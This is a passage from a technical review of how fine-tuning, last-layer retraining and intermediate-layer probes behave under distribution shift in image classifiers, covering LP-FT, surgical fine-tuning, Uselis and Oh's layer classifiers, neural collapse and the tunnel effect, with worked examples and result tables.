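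Balanced data may also be impossible to collect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was extremely strong in both the training and validation data. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent of these adds altered images to the training set to break the correlation. With so few minority examples, validation data became unreliable for choosing a method's settings.

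### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning retrains every layer, including the feature extractor. It usually gives higher accuracy than a linear probe on data like the retraining data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can be less accurate than a linear probe on data from a different distribution. In the paper, a pretrained model is retrained on labelled source data and tested on target data with the same classes, with no target labels used in training.

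A small linear network shows the mechanism. Its first layer combines two inputs into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its head multiplies that feature by v to give the prediction. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already found the right feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network predicts correctly once v = 1. Every source input lies along the first axis, for example (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1.

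- A linear probe changes only v. It finds v = 1 and is correct everywhere, including on the target input (0, 1).
- Full fine-tuning starts with a new head, v = 0, and changes all three weights. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero throughout the source data, so b₂ stays at 1. Meanwhile b₁ and v grow together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when v · b₁ = 1. That gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.

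The fine-tuned network predicts correctly on the source but gives 0.79 instead of 1 for the target input (0, 1). Its head has adjusted to an enlarged b₁, but b₂ has not changed to match. Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises from 0 and the target prediction is even lower earlier in training.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear networks whose target data include directions absent from the source data. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's error on the target data becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. On the source data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

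The remedy is to fit the head first and then fine-tune everything, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the example, the probe sets v = 1, the source error is already zero, and the second stage changes nothing. They compared the three methods on six source datasets and ten targets, using a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer with good pretrained features:

| Method | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
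|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything (LP-FT) | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The largest gap was on DomainNet, with sketches for training and photographs, clip art and paintings for testing. The probe scored 79.7% there and full fine-tuning scored 55.5%. But the probe also did better on sketches, so distribution shift alone does not explain the gap. Without DomainNet, the probe's average advantage on the targets falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

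Measurements of the features only partly match the linear theory. On Living-17, which tests familiar animal classes on new subtypes, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source features moved more, as predicted, but the target features moved almost as much, whereas in the example they do not move at all. LP-FT moved both about a twentieth as far as fine-tuning did.

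The probe's advantage also depends on good features and a large shift. If pretraining had produced b₂ = 1.5, the probe would predict 1.5 for (0, 1) and full fine-tuning about 1.18, which is closer to the truth. In the experiments, a weaker pretrained model reversed the order on Living-17's target, where fine-tuning scored 71% and the probe 66%. Fine-tuning also won by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10 closely.

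### Later tests of fitting the head first

The trade-off between source and target accuracy doesn't always appear. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) retrained a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six domains and tested it on the others. They used seven methods, including full fine-tuning and linear probing, and found that accuracy on unseen domains closely tracked accuracy on the domain used for retraining. Kumar and colleagues' DomainNet results fit this pattern, since the probe did better than full fine-tuning on both the sketches and the other styles. The trade-off in their averages comes from other datasets, which Li and colleagues did not use to test new domains.

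Evidence on LP-FT is mixed. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), where many clients adapt a shared model to their own, differing data, LP-FT consistently beat the other methods tested and reduced feature distortion. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT only delays the distortion. If the new task needs features that pretraining did not supply, the source error is still above zero after the first stage, which trains only the head, and the second stage then changes the lower layers. In its experiments, LP-FT distorted features about as much as full fine-tuning did, which lowered test performance. It proposes giving the lower layers a smaller learning rate throughout, so that the head can adapt before the features change much.

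### Choosing which block to retrain

With a few labelled target examples, retraining can address the shift directly. In their work on surgical fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues retrained one block at a time and froze the rest. They used ResNets with three or four blocks and a final linear layer, and found that the best block depended on the kind of shift:

| Dataset | What changes | No retraining | All layers | Best single block | Which block |
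|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input (corruption) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | Input (corruption) | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | Features (new subtypes) | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Features (new subtypes) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output (labels reversed) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Output (spurious correlation) | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
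| CelebA | Output (spurious correlation) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The advantage of retraining only part of the network over full fine-tuning ranged from 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip to less than one point on ImageNet-C and Living-17. On CIFAR-10-C, it shrank as the amount of target data grew.

Lee and colleagues proved two simple results that explain the two extremes of this pattern. Suppose a network's first layer outputs x₁ when it is positive and zero otherwise, and the head multiplies by 1. If a corruption swaps x₁ and x₂, the frozen first layer uses the wrong input, and no head can recover the right one. Retraining the first layer to use x₂ solves the problem. If the labels change sign instead, changing the head to −1 solves the problem, but retraining the first layer can't, because its output is never negative and the head still multiplies it by 1.

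They also proved that retraining too much can cause harm when target data are scarce, by much the same mechanism as in Kumar and colleagues' work. For example, training the same linear network on a source where the answer is x₁ gives b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and v = 1. In the target the answer is x₁ + x₂, but the small target sample contains only (0, 1). Retraining the first layer alone raises b₂ to 1, which makes the network correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning also raises the head v, which was already correct, and ends at v ≈ 1.27 and b₂ ≈ 0.79. The network then predicts 1.27 instead of 1 for (1, 0).

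In another experiment, they added noise to the weights of one block of a trained ResNet-26, then retrained each block in turn. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining all layers gave 87.8% and retraining only the last layer gave 33.7%. The damaged part is not always the best one to retrain, though. With noise in the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well as retraining the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8%).

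The choice of which layers to retrain mattered most when the target data had no labels. Lee and colleagues continuously adapted a network to unlabelled corrupted ImageNet images, training it to make more confident and consistent predictions. Retraining all layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while retraining only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

Lee and colleagues' test closest to current practice used CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions. On tumour slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), retraining only the embedding layer, which first processes the image patches, gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 90.1% for the last layer. On satellite images from other regions and years, retraining the last three blocks did best, with 44.9% compared with 38.9% for all layers. Lee and colleagues see the hospital shift as mainly a change in lighting and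 the satellite shift as a change in building shapes and spacing. Both interpretations fit the pattern, but they assigned these categories by judgement, and a new user would have to guess the category of a shift before choosing which block to retrain.

Trying every block on held-out target data avoids having to guess, but requires many training runs. Lee and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute, which scales each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but on CelebA it reached only 82.2%, four points below retraining only the best block.

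*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested gradient-based selection more exhaustively, by trying all 35 ways to choose three of a network's seven layer groups. The layer with the largest gradients was a good choice for retraining but not the best, and retraining the layers with the smallest gradients added 13 to 20 net errors. Retraining here repaired mistakes on ordinary test images, so the experiment tests the selection rule but not the link between distribution shift and depth.

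### Small changes at every depth

Some recent methods make small changes throughout the network instead of retraining one chosen block. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, still freezes some regions but gives the others small trainable additions whose size varies by region. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) retrains only the normalisation parameters, which rescale the features in every block. In its analysis, the outcome depends less on the distance between the source and target data than on how well the target training examples reflect that distance.

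The same kind of light retraining failed on a physics task. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) adapted networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations to new geometries, using 1,000 target examples. Retraining only the normalisation parameters and the head, 0.05% of the weights, was worse than training a new network from scratch in three of four settings and no better in the fourth. In one geometry-shift setting, full fine-tuning had an error of 0.0387, while an adapter that added 5% more weights and left the originals frozen had an error of 0.0412. The adapter therefore gave most of the benefit without changing the pretrained weights, but this required added modules that could alter the features inside the network.

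## Probing frozen networks layer by layer under shift

Last-layer retraining always puts the new linear head on the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh (2025) also tried the head at other depths of the frozen network, and on most of their datasets an earlier layer gave higher accuracy under shift.

### Intermediate layer classifiers

Uselis and Oh call their probes intermediate layer classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

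1. Take a network trained on source data and freeze all its weights.
2. Attach a linear classifier, W_l · r_l(x) + b_l, to the output r_l(x) of each layer l.
3. Train these classifiers together by minimising the sum of their losses. The network is frozen, so they do not affect one another.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on labelled data from the shifted distribution, and choose the best layer below the penultimate one.
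5. Discard everything above the chosen layer.

They repeated training with different learning rates and different strengths of a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and used the same shifted data to choose among these settings. Because step 4 excludes the penultimate layer, the "best layer" in their results can do worse than last-layer retraining, as it does in one case.

Uselis and Oh used mostly ResNets and small vision transformers that other researchers had trained. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used the ResNet-50s of Kirichenko and colleagues.

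They divide a ResNet into eight layers: a convolution, a normalisation, a pooling step, four residual stages, and the final average over the image grid. These differ from the eight residual blocks in this report's opening example. The feature counts they give for ResNet-18 fit this list, with 2,048 at layer 7 (512 channels on a 2×2 grid) and 512 at layer 8. Layer 7 is therefore the output of the last residual stage, and layer 8 is that output after averaging.

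The text of the paper mentions nine datasets, but its list contains ten, in four groups:

| What shifts | Datasets | Data for source-trained heads | Data for target-trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between colour and label | Coloured MNIST | Original training set | Half of the shifted test set |
| Group proportions | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiCelebA | Unbalanced training set | Group-balanced held-out images |
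| Image noise | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | Clean training set | Half of the corrupted images |
| Image style | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, cue-conflict, silhouettes | ImageNet | Not tested |

MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious cues. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Each cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. For the noise datasets, Uselis and Oh treated each type of corruption as a separate target and used only its strongest level.

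### Results for rare groups

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The figures for balanced training data come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest come from Uselis and Oh.

| Head | Data for the head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unbalanced training data | 74.9 | 46.9 | – |
| New, last layer | Unbalanced training data | 79.4 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
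| New, earlier layer | Unbalanced training data | 87.1 | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| New, last layer | Group-balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | – |
| New, last layer | Group-balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.6 | 76.4 |
| New, earlier layer | Group-balanced held-out data | 93.0 | 89.7 | 79.6 |

With source-trained heads, moving to an earlier layer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 26.0 on CelebA and 25.2 on MultiCelebA. This was enough to match Just Train Twice, which finds training examples likely to belong to a minority and then retrains the whole network with more weight on them. Just Train Twice reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Correct-N-Contrast, which also trains a new extractor, reaches 88.5% and 88.8%.

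Refitting the last layer on the same unbalanced data also helped, by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CelebA. Uselis and Oh call this intriguing but do not explain it. One likely cause is the penalty on the last layer's weights, since *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes a marked gain in robustness from refitting that layer on the training set with a heavy penalty of this type. Choosing the settings on shifted validation data may also contribute.

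When the head learned from balanced held-out data, the earlier layer's advantage shrank to 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.1 on CelebA and 3.2 on MultiCelebA. Most of the benefit of an earlier layer on these datasets therefore appears only when the head learns from biased data.

### Results for colour, noise and style

The gains from source-trained heads were smaller for the other shifts. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points for every network tested, including ResNets, DenseNets and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100-C, it rose by 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the transformer. On the ImageNet variants, the average gains were about 2 points for cue-conflict images and silhouettes, 0.91 for ImageNet-A and 0.34 for ImageNet-R. Uselis and Oh suggest that cue-conflict images and silhouettes gained more because a network has to recognise them by shape.

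With ample target labels, the type of network made a large difference. These are the gains over last-layer retraining, in percentage points:

| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | – |

The MultiCelebA gain is twice the 3.2 points in the previous table. The earlier layer scored about 79.5% in both comparisons, so the difference seems to come from the last layer's score.

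The transformer may have gained little from using an earlier layer partly because its best layer was so close to the last. On coloured MNIST, this was layer 7 of 8, which, by the paper's list of steps, comes after all five transformer blocks and just before the final normalisation. The ResNet's best layer there was layer 6, which leaves out a whole residual stage. In each network, the same layer was best for source-trained and target-trained heads, while the last layer was best on unshifted data.

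The advantage of earlier layers grew when target labels were scarce. With at most 3% of the balanced held-out images used to train the head, the gains were 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. However, the remaining labelled images were used to choose the layer and the settings. On Waterbirds, 3% of the 532 balanced images is about 16, so more than 500 were left for validation. A head on an earlier layer can therefore learn from very few examples, but someone with only 16 labelled images could not choose the layer this way.

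### Why the source-trained head fails on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, layers 7 and 8 perform almost equally with heads trained on target data (94.0% and 93.9%), but layer 7 does better with heads trained on source data (86.7% against 79.4%). Layer 8, the last layer, therefore still contains what a linear head needs to recognise the birds, but fitting the head on the biased source data lowers performance by 14.5 points, compared with 7.3 at layer 7.

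Kirichenko and colleagues' result with balanced training data helps explain the loss at layer 8. They refitted the last layer on training images only, using all 56 waterbirds on land and 56 images from each other group, and reached 90.2%, better than any earlier layer achieved with unbalanced data. On CelebA the same method gave 80.7%, close to the 82.0% from moving to an earlier layer. Balancing the source data can thus achieve about as much as using an earlier layer, although it requires group labels for the training set. Uselis and Oh did not try balanced source data at earlier layers, so it is unknown whether the two gains are cumulative.

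Retraining the head on balanced held-out images instead of balanced training images raised accuracy further, from 90.2% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 80.7% to 88.6% on CelebA. Memorisation could explain this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that networks classify minority training examples with the help of a few neurons that do not work for new minority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) found similar neurons on CelebA, and switching them off improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. A head retrained on the same training images can use these neurons, so it may rely less on the features that identify the bird.

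Uselis and Oh also suspect memorisation, and suggest that earlier layers suffer less from it. But this can't fully explain the difference between layers 7 and 8, because layer 8 only averages layer 7's output over the grid, which adds no trained weights. Both layers use the same learned extractor, and only the head differs. For a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid at layer 7, or 100,352 features, and 2,048 features at layer 8. A linear head on layer 8 has to treat all 49 positions alike. A linear head on layer 7 can do the same by repeating its weights at every position, but it can also weight the positions differently.

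Most of the Waterbirds gain thus comes from giving the head access to the image grid, not from removing learned layers. This fits the argument in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that the final average mixes bird and background features. The CelebA result is better evidence for a shallower extractor, because layer 5 alone reached 80.6% with source data, and using it means discarding the last two residual stages as well as the average.

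### The sensitivity score

Uselis and Oh propose that earlier layers generalise better because their features change less under shift. To test this, they compare the training and test images of one group, such as blond men, using the average squared distance between features at layer l:

dist_l(A, B) = mean of ‖r_l(a) − r_l(b)‖² over all pairs, with a from A and b from B.

The sensitivity score is

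sens_l = |1 − dist_l(train, test) / dist_l(train, train)|.

A score of 0 means that test images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from one another.

For example, suppose a group has two training images and two test images, and each layer has two features. The next layer divides the first feature by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Training images | Test images | dist(train, train) | dist(train, test) | Score |
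|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | (0, 0), (4, 0) | (0, 1), (4, 1) | 8 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Next layer | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the first row, the squared distances between training images, including each image's distance to itself, are 0, 16, 16 and 0, which average 8. The squared distances between training and test images are 1, 17, 17 and 1, which average 9. The score is therefore |1 − 9/8| = 0.125.

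The score rises sixteenfold from one layer to the next because the training images move closer together while the gap between training and test images stays the same. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the divergence between training and test images does not change. The second feature separates them completely at both layers, so the total variation distance is 1 at both.

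The general formula shows the same effect. If v_train and v_test are the variances of the two sets, summed over all features, and m is the distance between their means, then

sens_l = |v_test − v_train + m²| / (2 · v_train).

A layer that pulls the training images together reduces v_train and can raise the score even if it adds no new difference between training and test data. Neural collapse pulls together the images of each class. In Uselis and Oh's CIFAR networks, the classes were most compact at layer 8, relative to the distance between them, even on corrupted images. The score can also be 0 when the distributions differ, for instance if the test images are less spread out and v_train − v_test equals m².

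On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups, especially at deeper layers, and their scores were much lower at intermediate layers than at the penultimate one. Uselis and Oh interpret the lower scores as greater invariance to distribution shift. But in these datasets the shift mainly changes the size of each group, not the images within it. The score between two fresh samples from the same group should be close to 0 at every layer. The extractor has already learned from the training images, so a high score for a small group suggests memorisation rather than a change in the data. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the images do change, and the score was again lower at intermediate layers.

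As a second measure, Uselis and Oh sorted each feature's values from source and target images into 40 bins, computed the total variation distance between the two histograms, and averaged the distances over all features in the layer. Rare groups again differed most at the last layer. On the CIFAR datasets, layers with larger distances had lower accuracy. This measure can also rise with depth, because it is computed separately for each feature, and a later layer can turn a difference spread across several features into a difference in one.

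The MultiCelebA histograms contain only 40 images per group. Two samples of 40 drawn from the same uniform distribution over 40 bins would differ by about 0.5 on average, so sampling noise may account for much of the measured distance.

Work on detecting shifted images seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the middle layers. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compared ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted, restyled and AI-generated ones at each block of a vision transformer, and found that the two sets were easiest to separate in the middle blocks. The paper suggests that the last blocks mainly encode the class and may lose information about other changes in the image. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) also found rich signals of distribution shift in the intermediate layers of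 pretrained models.

The two sets of findings are compatible because a detector can use any direction in which the images differ, while the sensitivity score averages over all of them. In the example above, the first layer has a low score even though its second feature identifies every test image. A low score therefore does not show that a layer is invariant to the shift, since the layer may still encode the shift clearly in directions that a good head can ignore.

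### Choosing the layer with target labels

The best layer varied between datasets, even for the same network and type of shift. For ResNet-18 with target-trained heads, layer 6 was best on CIFAR-10-C, 5.4 points above layer 8. On CIFAR-100-C, layer 7 was best at 45.0%, compared with 44.0% for layer 8 and 42.7% for layer 6. Choosing layer 6 based on the CIFAR-10-C results would therefore have done worse on CIFAR-100-C than last-layer retraining. Layer 7 was the safest choice because it beat layer 8 on every dataset in the ResNets, though often by only about a point.

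Someone using the method therefore needs a way to choose the layer. Uselis and Oh rely on labelled target data, as is common in research on distribution shift, but Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) object in *Vertical Fusion* that such data are often unavailable in practice.

Uselis and Oh chose the layer on the test images themselves for the ImageNet variants, which they considered too small to divide, and for the experiments with ample target labels, which they present as upper limits. This favours earlier layers, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If seven layers were equally accurate and each measurement had an independent random error of 1 point, the highest of the seven would be 1.35 points too high on average. The true effect is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same images and their errors are similar, but it could still account for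 gains as small as 0.34 points on ImageNet-R. The 26-point gain on CelebA is too large to explain this way, and the validation and test images there were separate.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the images used to choose the layer came from the same held-out set as those used to train the target-trained heads. Using labelled target images from this set only to choose a layer gave 87.1% and 82.0%, while using them to refit the last layer gave 92.9% and 88.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model and not just to tune settings. The source-trained results are still informative about the features, but they do not show the best use of the available labels.

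One alternative is to choose the layer with source labels only. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for probes that detect false answers from language models:

1. Set aside one question-answering dataset as the target and use five others as sources.
2. In each source dataset, use 70% of the questions to find the direction between the average features of true and false answers.
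3. Measure how well that direction separates true from false answers in the other 30%.
4. Choose the layer with the best average result across the five sources.

This avoids using target labels, but it tests each direction on the same dataset that produced it, so it favours layers that work well without a shift. In Uselis and Oh's ResNets, accuracy on unshifted data generally rose with depth, so this rule would tend to choose the last layer. Fitting the direction on four sources and testing it on the fifth would be closer to the real task.

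### Controls for width and type of head

Earlier layers in a ResNet have more features, and a linear head with more features has more weights. To check whether this explains the gains, Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training features vary most. In a separate experiment, they replaced the linear head with a small network that has one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The table shows both tests for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C with target-trained heads, in per cent:

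| Layer | Features | Linear head | Linear head, 512 features | Linear head, second experiment | Nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |

With equal widths, layer 6 was still 4.7 points better than layer 8, compared with 5.4 before, so width explains little of the gain. Layer 6 was also better than layer 7, so the gain comes from leaving out the last residual stage and not just the final average.

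A nonlinear head did not close the gap either. It improved accuracy at layer 8 by only 0.7 points, so the last layer does not seem to hold much useful information that a linear head misses. In the vision transformer, the nonlinear head slightly lowered last-layer accuracy, from 74.7% to 74.5%, and raised the best earlier-layer accuracy from 76.0% to 77.1%.

Both controls used target-trained heads and noisy images. Neither tested source-trained heads on rare groups, where the gains were largest and the layers differ far more in width. At layer 5, ResNet-50 has about 400,000 features for a 224-pixel image, compared with 2,048 at layer 8. The controls therefore support an effect of depth on CIFAR-10-C, but they don't show how much of the CelebA gain comes from width.

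A more powerful head can also do harm when target data are scarce. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on the balanced held-out images, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

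Retraining the last block, like Uselis and Oh's method, freezes the network at an earlier layer, but it trains the block after that layer instead of a linear head. On CelebA, retraining the last block lowered accuracy by 5.3 points compared with retraining only the last layer, whereas Uselis and Oh's linear head on an earlier layer raised it by 1.1. With little data, freezing at an earlier layer worked better with a linear head than with a trainable block.

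### Later work on vision transformers

Di Salvo and colleagues agree that using a single earlier layer brings little benefit in vision transformers, and attribute this to the similarity between the transformers' layers. They propose joining the outputs of all twelve blocks of a frozen transformer, compressing them to 256 features with a small trained network, and classifying the result. Because this method uses every block, it does not need target data to choose a layer.

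They compared this with the best single layer, using nonlinear heads and a transformer pretrained without labels (DINOv2). The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| CelebA | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Corrupted ImageNet, 200 classes | 66.8 | 67.6 |

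The gains are small, and the Waterbirds and CelebA figures are not comparable with those of Uselis and Oh, who reported worst-group results. The combined head is also larger than a single-layer head, so some of its advantage may come from the extra capacity.

In a follow-up, *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (March 2026) found a clearer benefit from earlier layers. They criticise methods that assume the type of shift is known in advance, including Uselis and Oh's, because users of general-purpose models rarely know it. They fitted linear heads on eleven image datasets using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The last layers became less useful as the new data differed more from the pretraining data. When they fine-tuned the transformer on each dataset before fitting the heads, the last layers were best.

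Odonnat and colleagues found the same trend in their larger survey of November 2026. In both studies, the shift is between the pretraining data and the new task, and the heads learn from the new task's labels. Uselis and Oh's transformers, by contrast, were trained on the same task as the test, and only corruption or colour changed. The 2026 results therefore support using earlier layers when a pretrained model is applied to unfamiliar data, but they do not show whether a head trained on biased source data will work for rare groups.

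## Why late layers can lose useful information

Probes show at which layer accuracy on a target starts to fall, but not why. One proposed cause is compression. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes, so late layers can shrink every other difference between images. For example, a network trained to tell animals from vehicles might have a middle layer with one feature for the class and another for fur length. If the next layer multiplies the class feature by 10 and fur length by 0.01, the network's own task becomes easier. But a new head that has to tell long-haired cats from short-haired ones needs the fur-length feature, which is now a thousand times smaller relative to the class feature.

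The cost depends on the target. A head that sorts drawings into animals and vehicles doesn't need fur length, so it loses nothing.

### Neural collapse

In its extreme form, compression leaves only the class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state, neural collapse, in 2020. They found it in networks that kept training after they already classified every training image correctly. It has four properties:

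- The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the C class means have equal length, and every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1).
- The final classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle. They sum to zero, so any two determine the third, and all three lie in a plane. With C classes, collapsed features vary in only C − 1 directions, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

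The usual measure of the first property divides the variance within classes by the variance between class means, so it is 0 when collapse is complete. If one class has features at 0 and 2 and another at 10 and 12, the variance within each class is 1, the variance between the means is 25, and the ratio is 0.04.

*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, with balanced classes, a standard loss and a penalty on large weights, the best possible solutions are approximately collapsed, meaning that examples of the same class have nearly identical final features. These solutions get closer to full collapse as depth grows. A collapsed arrangement would have the lowest loss if training could place the final features anywhere, and a deep network can produce almost any arrangement while adding little to the weight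 penalty.

A rough calculation shows why this adds less to the weight penalty in a deeper network. Suppose L residual blocks contribute equally, each with weights of size 1/L. The penalty is the sum of their squares, L × 1/L² = 1/L, which approaches zero as L grows. If each block has two linear layers, the product of their weights has to be about 1/L, so each weight is about 1/√L and the sum no longer shrinks. For such blocks, the proof requires the penalty's strength to decrease with depth.

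The theorem describes the training data at the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training may never reach. Hill and colleagues, for example, found no collapse in their last-layer retraining experiments.

### Numerical rank

Measuring partial compression requires a finer scale. In their 2023 paper on the tunnel effect, Masarczyk and colleagues used numerical rank, the number of directions in which a layer's features vary appreciably. They computed the variances along the features' main directions (the singular values of the covariance matrix) and counted those above a thousandth of the largest. If the variances are 100, 20, 0.5 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 and the rank is 3.

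Numerical rank can fall without any loss of information. If the next layer multiplies only the first feature by 10, its variance becomes 10,000, the threshold rises to 10 and the rank drops to 2. The other features haven't changed, so a linear head could still use them. But a head trained for a limited time may not learn to use features that are much smaller than the others. A drop in probe accuracy can therefore mean that information is missing or that it has become hard to use.

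### Finding the tunnel

According to the tunnel effect hypothesis, a large classifier has two parts. The lower layers make the classes linearly separable. The upper layers, called the tunnel, compress the features, which adds little accuracy and harms performance on new data. The start of the tunnel is therefore a natural place to split the network into g and f.

To locate the tunnel, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a linear probe for the source task at every layer. The tunnel begins at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% by a stricter rule. For a network with 90% accuracy, the 95% rule requires a probe accuracy of 85.5%. They tested a fully connected network (MLP), VGG-19 (a convolutional network without skip connections) and ResNet-34. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds downsized ImageNet photographs.

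| Network | Source data | Tunnel starts, 95% rule | Tunnel starts, 98% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | Layer 17 | Layer 17 |

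More than half of VGG-19's layers belong to the tunnel, while ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 has only a few tunnel layers. The tunnel's boundary is also less clear in the ResNet. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold used to locate the boundary from 95% to 98% moves the boundary by nine layers.

Inside the tunnels of the MLP and VGG-19, numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. In VGG-19, the classes became more compact and their centres moved apart, as in neural collapse. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, which spiked at layer 29, the end of its second-to-last residual stage.

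The split appeared early in training, when the rank of VGG-19's deep layers collapsed within the first 75 steps. The weights of these layers then changed much less than those of lower layers, but the changes still mattered, because resetting the deep layers to their initial weights sharply reduced accuracy.

With more layers added, the MLP's tunnel still began at the fourth layer, so the extra depth only lengthened the tunnel. Training on fewer classes also lengthened it. With three of CINIC-10's ten classes, ResNet-34's tunnel began at layer 9 instead of layer 17. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network if they had at least as many layers as it had before its tunnel.

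### What the tunnel does to new classes

Masarczyk and colleagues measured transfer by fitting linear probes to ten CIFAR-100 classes on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Because the probes were trained on target data from new classes, the experiment doesn't test whether the original head, or any head fitted on the source data, still recognises the original classes after a shift.

Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined as rank fell. This shared decline is weak evidence that falling rank reduces accuracy, because many things change with depth. The ResNet gives a more specific match, with rank and accuracy on the new classes both spiking at layer 29. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections, the rank spike disappeared and the drop in accuracy on the new classes became more severe.

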